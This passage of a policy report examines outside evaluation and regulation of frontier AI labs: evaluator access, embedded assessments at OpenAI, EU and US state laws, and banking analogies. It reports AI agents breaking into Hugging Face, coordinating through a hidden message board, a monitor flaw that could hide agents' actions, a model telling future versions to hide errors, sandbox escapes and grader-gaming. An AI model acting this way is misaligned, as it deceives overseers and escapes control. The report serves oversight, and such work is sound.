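They suggest AL1 for a minor update, AL2 for a significant jump in ability, and AL3 when abilities change dramatically or the release decision depends on the result. The levels describe only what an evaluator receives, so an unskilled evaluator with AL3 access could still reach a worse conclusion than a skilled one with AL1.

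Technical tools can resolve some of the conflict between access and secrecy. In a double-blind test, which Singapore's institute has tried, the developer never sees the questions and the evaluator never sees the weights. Such a test can run in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that runs an agreed program and releases only the agreed result. Hiding the questions would prevent the kind of contamination that ruined SWE-bench Verified, because the developer could not train on them. But Charnock and colleagues note that these tools are still inefficient for very large computations and that enclaves require all parties to be online at once. An enclave also can't show by itself that the company loaded the same weights its customers use.

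### Auditing a company as well as its models

An evaluator with perfect knowledge of a model would still not have known how OpenAI handled its monitors and its staff's observations before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call it an "abstraction error" to judge a whole organisation by examining one component. They want auditors to examine computing hardware, security, internal use of models and how the company makes safety decisions, as well as the models themselves.

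Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a wider view of the company's risks. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet perform an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, because the technical and organisational methods don't exist.

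An audit can also go out of date within days, since companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would probably get some of this auditing work. The contributors may not all endorse every claim in the paper.

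METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows what access a well-connected evaluator could get before a release. According to METR (2026), OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and a guide to setting up its Codex harness. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire from METR's pilot Frontier Risk Report. The questionnaire covered the company's safety practices as well as its models. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

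METR has since proposed, in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, studying a developer's internal incidents, whether its agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Evaluators could not assess any of these by querying a finished model.

University researchers rarely get even as much access as METR did in June. Brundage and colleagues say that most outside assessments use only public information and publicly available products. Academic groups are normally limited to these. A company can update or retire a model while a doctoral student is spending a year studying it, so that nobody can repeat the work. Charnock and colleagues therefore ask companies to keep older models available to researchers. Universities have more freedom with open-weight models, which they can inspect and retrain as they like. Charnock and colleagues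 drew many of their deeper access methods from research on such models. Academics can therefore develop methods that evaluators later use inside companies, even though none of the four organisations that OpenAI admitted in November 2026 was a university.

### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate. They sent three people, who originally had two days on site. The work took six days over three visits, Reuters reported in October, and the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they noticed gaps in the data.

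The researchers' skill mattered here, because someone less familiar with agents' records might not have noticed that anything was missing. If they had left after two days, they would have had to judge the attack from incomplete records. An outsider usually can't prove that a set of records is complete. The company could partly solve this by numbering every run automatically as it begins, so that a missing run would leave a gap in the numbering.

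The investigators also had little time for the amount of material. Three people working ten hours a day for six days would have had 180 hours on site, or about 15 minutes for each of the roughly 700 agents that took part in the attack. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they wrote in their report had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, who said these AI agents' analyses were often wrong or overconfident. Mother Jones is a critical source, and its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the admissions come from the investigators.

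The outsiders reconstructed a great deal under these conditions, but tracing the behaviour to its origin took OpenAI's own training records.

At the same time, METR and Redwood were testing a different arrangement. From July 21 to August 11, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers saw internal code and documents and talked to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who used company devices that never left the building. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not checked the fixes.

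In three weeks inside OpenAI, the evaluators found specific faults that the company could fix. The public learned much less, because OpenAI received a 61-page report and everyone else got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information and the evaluators could not disclose those redactions, so readers couldn't tell whether anything important was missing. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

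### Why evaluators want to watch the training

Most outside tests have examined a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late because a model can do severe harm while only the company is using it, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. It adds that many risks depend on the company's controls as much as on the model, and that a finished model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo notes that testing the final version could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

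Much of the dispute about training concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards for its results. An evaluator who can query several checkpoints from this stage can see when a behaviour appeared, and one who also has the records of tasks and rewards may be able to find out why. Suppose an agent hides its mistakes in 1% of runs at one checkpoint and 12% at a later one. If a training task between the two gave a higher reward when the agent didn't mention an error, the evaluator has a probable cause that they could not have identified from the final model alone.

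Training can also hide a problem without fixing it. If a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it deceiving someone, the model may stop deceiving people or learn to deceive them in ways the monitor misses. Both results look the same in a test that uses the same monitor. METR's proposal includes checking whether training has suppressed evidence of worse behaviour.

OpenAI has published some evidence for Apollo's case. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions telling future versions of itself to hide errors and rule-breaking from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Joint research by Apollo and OpenAI has found that, as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour what they think the grader wants over what the user asked for. OpenAI already tracks warning signs across its training runs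 and uses them in deciding how to proceed, so outside assessors would partly be checking existing records.

In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, OpenAI said that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the versions it was considering for launch. But evaluators can't explain a change in behaviour from checkpoints alone, and a developer has more reason to keep the training tasks and rewards secret than the checkpoints.

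A company might object that some of these problems are smaller than they seem. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of "metagaming", in which a model reasons about what a test is looking for. OpenAI found that models that did this a lot respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might expect. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models. These findings weaken Apollo's third reason somewhat. But the comparison required both the test results and the records of real use, and no outsider has both.

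### What OpenAI promised and what it signed

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged that the company would give embedded evaluators the access of an employee, and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access". Later that month, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". The one-page accord included independent evaluation among its four safety measures but did not specify how evaluators should work.

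More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter on the terms of outside evaluation, asking for independent control of findings, broad access to companies and protection from retaliation. Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator before settling what Faculty could see or how it would report.

In negotiations as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had reportedly progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports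 from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks differ considerably.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months assessing whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Only agreed claims, models and periods, and only staff OpenAI has approved |
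| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Spend six weeks assessing OpenAI's own alignment tests | No published results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Use its tools to study models' internals and help debug training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

These terms fall short of what most people would understand by employee-like access. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. As Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports,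 she thinks conversations with employees matter because "they help you find your blind spots". If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

The assessments are also limited in scope. In thezvi's view, none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an outside evaluator's main concern. By the standards of *Frontier AI Auditing*, they are studies of particular questions, not audits of the company.

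OpenAI explains the limits by saying that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that access depends on what each assessment needs. According to Lama Ahmad, its frontier assurances lead, that access includes "some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". These are reasonable grounds for starting with a pilot, but the lack of standards was just as obvious in September, when OpenAI made the larger promise.

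Some of the terms are better than in earlier assessments. Transluce will report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. METR and Redwood had no such freedom in their review of the monitoring system.

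Another rule bars Apollo from publishing what it learns in conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an employee mentioned that a monitor was off for two weeks, for example, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or its own evidence, perhaps from the system's logs. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions, so the public would know that something was missing but not what it was.

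Within three weeks the arrangement was in dispute. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was not providing the access it had agreed to and was treating the assessment's entire scope as "part of a model's training". Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, accused Meinke of misrepresenting the initial access the company had planned. Chen said that assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, its transcripts, its monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused.

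Without that detail, outsiders can't tell who is right, but they can see why the scope matters. Apollo is supposed to assess, among other things, the claim that training did not give models an incentive to undermine their developers' control. Evidence from part of the training can disprove this claim but can't establish it. If training has ten stages and a harmful incentive appeared in one of them, an evaluator who sees three stages has a 70% chance of missing it, even if nobody chose those three to hide anything. Nightingale predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) describes the same concern.

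Such a report would still be useful if it explained exactly which records were missing, but less so to a government trying to decide whether OpenAI's next model is safe.

### What evaluators owe the companies they assess

An evaluator can depend on a company for money, access, permission to publish and future work. Refusing payment removes only the first of these. Transluce is taking no fee for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides the devices and workspace. But Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 for a longer assessment with broader access, and OpenAI has not yet agreed to the details. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

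The best evidence that this affects reports comes from METR and Redwood. They said they had changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments. They also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in writing and redacting it. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. Other evaluators may weigh the same risk without disclosing it.

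Evaluators can have other close ties to developers. Apollo has done joint research with OpenAI, including work on training methods meant to prevent models from deceiving people, so it may end up assessing techniques it helped to test. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. None of this shows that Apollo or Goodfire would hide a problem, and Apollo's public quarrel with OpenAI suggests that Apollo, at least, is willing to annoy the company.

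Some protections companies want for their secrets would increase this dependence. One measure under discussion in October would bar evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. That would reduce the risk of leaks, but an evaluator with a single client has more to lose if the client ends the arrangement. The measure would also stop evaluators from learning at several companies at once.

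Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, and that staff observe a cooling-off period when they move between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that don't make them reliant on the companies they audit. OpenAI's protocols already cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. To oversee auditors, Brundage and colleagues suggest a nonprofit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American body that inspects public companies' auditors. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. That could make evaluators answerable to someone other than their clients, but they would still need a developer's consent to enter its laboratory.

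## Laws that oblige developers to open up

Outside evaluators need a developer's consent unless a law gives them, or a government, the right to inspect the company. Several governments have begun to create that right. Their laws differ in what the developer must show, who sees it, what triggers the duty and what the penalty is for refusing. They also close different parts of the information gap. A duty to send documents, for example, gives outsiders facts but not access, computing power or know-how.

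### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are. Providers of the most advanced models, currently those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, have extra duties to assess and reduce risks. The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks the Office's powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

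Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance, without waiting for an accident. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the Commission can fine a company for refusing a request without first proving that its model is dangerous.

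Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model itself if the documents are not enough to judge compliance. The Office can also test it to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The European Commission's *Article 92* mentions access through programming interfaces and to source code, which left open how deep an evaluation could go.

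The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10, specifies what access to a model may include. Access may extend to the model's weights, the machines that host it, and the ability to inspect and alter its state while it runs. It may include every level of access that the provider's own employees have. Anthropic and OpenAI promised their embedded evaluators similar access in September, but under the EU regulation the Commission decides what employee-level access covers. The Commission can also set a minimum speed for the model's responses. It can order the company to switch off logging that would record the Commission's tests, which would make it harder for the company to train its next model on the test questions.

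The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests. It must consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with any provider, and whether they have had a contract with one in the previous 12 months. Such ties do not automatically exclude anyone, but a strict reading of the regulation could disqualify many of the people who know most about testing frontier models. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, for example, all signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026. The Commission could instead appoint members of its scientific panel directly.

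The Commission can keep a model off the EU market before opening formal proceedings if it has initial evidence of a breach and there is an urgent risk of serious damage. Otherwise, a company facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings.

### The Code of Practice

Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts wrote. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* describes it as a voluntary tool meant to give signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but Meta refused.

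Signatories agree to have qualified outside evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone suitable. After release, they must give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test responsibly, which resembles the legal safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues wanted American companies to offer.

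Evaluators still don't decide what they see. The company judges who is qualified, and the Code requires "adequate" access without saying how much that is. Departing from the Code is not in itself illegal, so the Commission would have to show a breach of the Act to penalize a signatory that gives too little access. But the Commission can now find out what access evaluators received. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the first information requests covered what access laboratories gave evaluators and how they followed up the evaluators' recommendations. A company could be fined for a false answer, regardless of what its contract allowed the evaluator to publish.

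### The Commission's first requests

By August 26 the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Most concerned copyright and went to companies that had neither published detailed training-data summaries nor taken part in informal talks. Separate requests on safety and security went to developers of some of the most advanced models. In these, the Commission asked, among other things, how the companies would stop a person or another AI system from stealing a model. The Commission described the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation (AFP, 2026, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*).

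The more revealing case began in July, when OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission about models that had broken into other organisations during tests, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, though The Next Web had not independently verified that report. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and asked whether they had affected any organisation in the EU. The replies arrived on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

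In December, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies. Nobody outside the Commission and the two companies knows whether the replies contained anything new. Still, officials noticed that the companies had volunteered incomplete information, and could make the companies answer again. METR and Redwood also noticed gaps in OpenAI's records during their investigation, but had to rely on OpenAI's willingness to fill those gaps.

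The companies may dispute whether the Act applied, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

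The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test met that description once the agents reached real servers, while the companies could reply that the phrase refers to deliberate trials with real users. Bloomberg's sources suggested another argument, that the incidents showed a failure to assess risk during internal research. OpenAI's case is harder because one of the models in the attack was already on the market. If the companies win, the Commission will have strong powers over released models but weak ones over internal use, where the summer's incidents happened.

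Strong regulatory powers can also make companies less willing to share voluntarily. In July Euronews (2026) reported that leading laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had favoured evaluations with UK AISI because it has no regulatory power. A developer takes less risk by showing a model to an institute that cannot fine it. Governments might therefore learn more from having both a testing institute and a regulator than from having only one, provided the institute does not pass everything it learns to the regulator.

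### An American reporting duty and its repeal

The United States briefly had a national reporting rule. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to tell the federal government about their training activities, who owned and possessed the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model cause harm. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly genetic sequences. Kolt and colleagues noted that the order did not specify exactly what the reports had to contain or their format.

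In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring developers to file quarterly reports that would also cover large training runs planned for the next six months. Regulators can need information from a developer to establish the jurisdiction that would let them demand it. The rule would have eased this problem by making developers report large runs before starting them. The Bureau had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it on January 20, 2025.

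The repeal shows that the information gap depends partly on policy. Developers knew as much on January 21 as they had on January 19, and the technology had not changed, but the government had lost its legal right to their test results. Officials could still obtain results through the American institute's voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, but only with the companies' cooperation.

It is a weak test in other respects. The reports were confidential, so nobody outside government can compare what officials learned before and after the repeal. The duty didn't last long enough for officials to learn much about using the reports. It also covered only facts, so its repeal is no evidence of how quickly a government could acquire computing power or tacit knowledge.

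### Incident reports and audits in the states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

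The reporting duty is narrower than it might seem. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A model's deception of its developer can count without injury, but only if it subverts the developer's controls, happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they attacked Hugging Face, so the duty to report would depend on whether their hidden message board amounted to deceiving OpenAI, and whether a hacking test was designed to elicit such deception.

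New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and assess developers. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, the fines in both states matter less than the public embarrassment of a lawsuit.

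A short reporting deadline doesn't help if a company hasn't noticed the incident. Some of Anthropic's breaches dated back to April, but the company found them only in July, when it searched its records after OpenAI's announcement. Under either law, Anthropic's time to report would have started in July. OpenAI went public about a day after connecting its agents to the attack, so a 72-hour rule would have made little difference.

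The summaries of internal risk could therefore matter more than the incident reports, because a developer must send them even when nothing has gone wrong. They also concern models that outsiders otherwise hear little about. But they summarise the developer's own assessment, so if the company never asked whether its agents could communicate through a software service, the summary sent to the state would not cover that question.

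Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of developers from 2028. An auditor can look for a question the developer left out if the audit covers how the company uses models internally. As with California's private verification scheme under SB 813, the value of the audits depends largely on who chooses the auditor and whether the auditor sees the company's records or only its account of them.

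### The FRONTIER Act

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act want Congress to set up independent checking nationally. The bill would require the largest developers to retain licensed verification organisations to judge whether the developers' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), who advocate this model, argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public learned of the summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them.

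That is true of Anthropic's incidents, which no victim had publicly attributed to the company. It is only partly true of OpenAI's, because Hugging Face detected and announced the attack before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. The argument is strongest for incidents that stay inside a company, where there is no victim to notice them. A licensed verifier might not discover those either, but it could ask to see the logs.

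The bill had bipartisan support in August 2026, but Congress had not passed it by late September, so the federal government still relied on voluntary agreements.

### A precedent for university researchers

Most of these laws do little for academics, because the information goes to officials, auditors or evaluators that the company accepts. For large online platforms, however, Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers who study risks such as disinformation or harm to children apply for internal data. A national regulator, usually in the country where the platform has its EU base, decides whether they qualify.

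Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. The platform has 15 days after the regulator's request to ask for changes if it lacks the data or if access would endanger its security or trade secrets. If it does, it must suggest another way to provide what the researchers need. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act.

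A legal right to data is of little use to researchers, such as doctoral students, whose projects end before it can be enforced. The EU's Digital Services Act became law in 2022, but its detailed rules on access for vetted researchers applied only from October 29, 2025. That month the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get even publicly accessible data, which Article 40 of the Act also covers. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to such data.

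Article 40 does not cover AI models as such, but an equivalent for AI would solve a problem embedded evaluators have faced, which is that the developer chooses who evaluates it. OpenAI approves each Apollo employee it lets in, whereas under Article 40 a platform cannot reject a researcher because it dislikes her earlier work. The scheme would be harder to apply to models than to data, since a useful study might need months of computing time on the developer's machines. A regulator could start with modest requests, such as keeping a retired model available for a year.

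### What the laws can supply

| Law | What the company must show | Who sees it | Trigger | Part of the gap it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 91 | Documents and answers | European Commission | A request | Facts |
| AI Act, Article 92 | The model, up to employee-level access | Commission and its experts | Insufficient documents or a suspected systemic risk | Access, some capacity |
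| Code of Practice | Models, including versions with few safeguards | Evaluators the company accepts | Placing a high-risk model on the market | Access |
| SB 53 | Incidents and summaries of internal risk | California's emergency office | An incident, or a regular schedule | Facts |
| RAISE Act | Incidents | New York state | An incident | Facts |
| SB 315 | Evidence for an audit | Independent auditor | Every year from 2028 | Facts, possibly access |
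| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Platform data | Vetted researchers | A regulator's request | Access |

Article 92 makes developers share a little of their capacity, because they have to run the model fast enough for the tests. The Commission still has to design those tests and pay the testers, and Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that fewer than a third of the office's staff work on AI safety. No law in the table compels anyone to hand over tacit knowledge. The closest provision is also in Article 92, which lets the AI Office hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer about its internal testing. In that dialogue, an official can ask an engineer why a particular result looked wrong.

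### Can anyone use the reports?

These laws achieve little if officials cannot interpret what companies send them, and a company can answer every question truthfully and still reveal very little. Under the EU's rules on training data, for example, leading commercial developers had given only broad descriptions of their data by January 2026, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*, although Hugging Face had published detailed ones using the Commission's template. Officials can easily recognise a vague list of websites, but they would find it much harder to recognise a vague account of how a developer tested a model for deception.

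The reply is that regulators learn to interpret reports with practice. Suppose that in the first year one developer reports 12 occasions on which agents tried to leave a sandbox and another reports none. An official can't tell whether the second company has safer agents or weaker monitoring. She can ask both companies how many of their runs they monitored, learn that the second checked only 5%, and require the same information in every later report. By the third year she can compare incident rates across companies and see whether they are rising.

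Kolt and colleagues want independent specialists to also see safety reports and advise the government on what to ask for, so officials would not have to learn everything themselves. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers set clear standards for what companies publish, which would make reports easier to compare.

The October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic slightly support the reply, since officials could tell within weeks of gaining their powers that the companies' accounts were inadequate. But spotting an omission is easier than judging a complete answer, so the Commission's assessment of the companies' answers will be a better test. To learn, an office also needs to receive comparable reports for several years. The federal reporting duty lasted less than 15 months, and California lets large developers propose their own schedules for internal-risk summaries. California's incident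 reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the state will not begin publishing an anonymised annual summary until 2027, so for now its officials will have to learn to interpret the reports largely without outside critics.

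## How regulators of banks, reactors, medicines and aircraft handled the same gap

Regulators in older industries have had decades to learn to interpret companies' reports. Many started with the same disadvantage as an AI regulator, since a bank knows its borrowers better than its supervisor does and an aircraft maker knows its software better than the officials who certify it.

### Banks that measured their own risk

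Banking provides the closest test of letting developers define safety practice. In the 2000s, regulators accepted that large banks understood their own risks best and let them calculate a safety requirement themselves.

A bank's capital is the money from shareholders and retained profits that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Under Basel I, a 1988 international agreement, banks sorted their assets into a few groups with fixed "risk weights". A company loan normally had a 100% weight, so a bank that lent €10 million needed 8% of the full amount, or €800,000, in capital. It needed the same amount whether the borrower was solid or nearly bankrupt, which gave it a reason to choose riskier borrowers who would pay more interest.

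Under Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could instead estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year, and a formula turned the estimate into a risk weight. If the risk weight was 50%, the €10 million loan needed only €400,000 of capital. Supervisors had to approve each model, and the bank had to show that it had already used the model internally for at least three years. After that, it had to check the model against actual defaults every year. But many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, so supervisors had a lot to check.

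*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, *Journal of Finance*, 2022) tested whether the banks' estimates were accurate, using the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample had adopted the new approach, but they made about half the loans.

The banks moved their loans to the new approach gradually, as supervisors approved the models, so for several years a bank's own estimates could determine the capital required for some of its loans but not others. A company might borrow from two such banks, only one of which had moved its loan. Both banks had to estimate the company's chance of defaulting in the next year, so their estimates should have been similar. Behn and colleagues found that the estimate was 22% to 29% lower where it determined the capital requirement. For a typical borrower, this cut the required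 capital by 12.5% to 17.5%.

The low estimates were also wrong. Between 2008 and 2012, banks predicted that an average of 1.8% of the loans under the new approach would default within a year, and between 2.1% and 3.0% did. Where estimates did not affect capital, banks predicted defaults about right in 2008 and slightly overestimated them afterwards. The difference persisted through the recovery, so the recession can't explain it. Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for loans under the new approach by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

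Ignorance does not explain the underestimates either. The models that determined capital were better than the others at telling which borrowers would default. Banks also charged more interest on the loans under the new approach, an average of 8.8% rather than 7.9%, which suggests that they knew these loans were risky. The underestimates were largest at banks short of capital, and where the rules left more of the calculation to the bank.

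Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of outright fraud. When a portfolio moved to the new approach, the banks' risk estimates became less accurate for new loans, but the banks did not lower their estimates for existing customers. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim at it. An AI evaluation could become less reliable in the same way without anyone lying, for instance if a team tried three reasonable test set-ups and kept the one that gave the most reassuring score.

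The study covers one country and five years, but it is the best available evidence on what happens when the best-informed party measures its own risk for a regulator. The errors favoured the banks even though supervisors had approved their models. Behn and colleagues could show this only because the law made every bank report to the same register, which let them compare banks' estimates with each other and with the outcomes.

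The Basel Committee acknowledged in *Finalising Basel III* (2017) that banks had an incentive to minimise their risk weights, and that these varied between banks by far more than real differences in risk could explain. It still thought that banks' internal models should measure risk more accurately than its own standard method, so it kept most of them but set a floor. When the floor applies in full, a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard method would give. The Committee withdrew internal models altogether for shares and for operational risk, such as fines for misconduct. An AI regulator could copy this compromise by accepting a developer's own evaluations but requiring certain safeguards on the largest models, however reassuring the results.

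In March 2026 American regulators proposed going further by removing the "advanced approaches" from the capital rules, according to *Regulatory Capital* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, one of the agencies involved. The law firm Orrick (2026) explains that these approaches rely on banks' internal models and that the change would affect banks with at least $700 billion in assets. Those banks could still use models for losses from trading. Schroeder (2026) reported in *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year* that the Federal Reserve expected to vote on the final rules by the end of December.

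A regulator can take the method away from companies and still set a lenient requirement. Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026) reports that the proposals would cut the big Wall Street banks' capital requirements by about 5%, whereas a 2023 draft, which the banks lobbied hard to soften, would have raised them by up to 20%.

### Inspectors at the reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) dealt with the information gap by stationing its own employees at operating power plants and at reactors under construction, through its *Resident Inspector Program*. Every operating plant has at least two full-time inspectors, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gives the NRC authority to inspect, so its staff do not need the owner's consent, unlike the embedded evaluators at AI companies, who need the company's.

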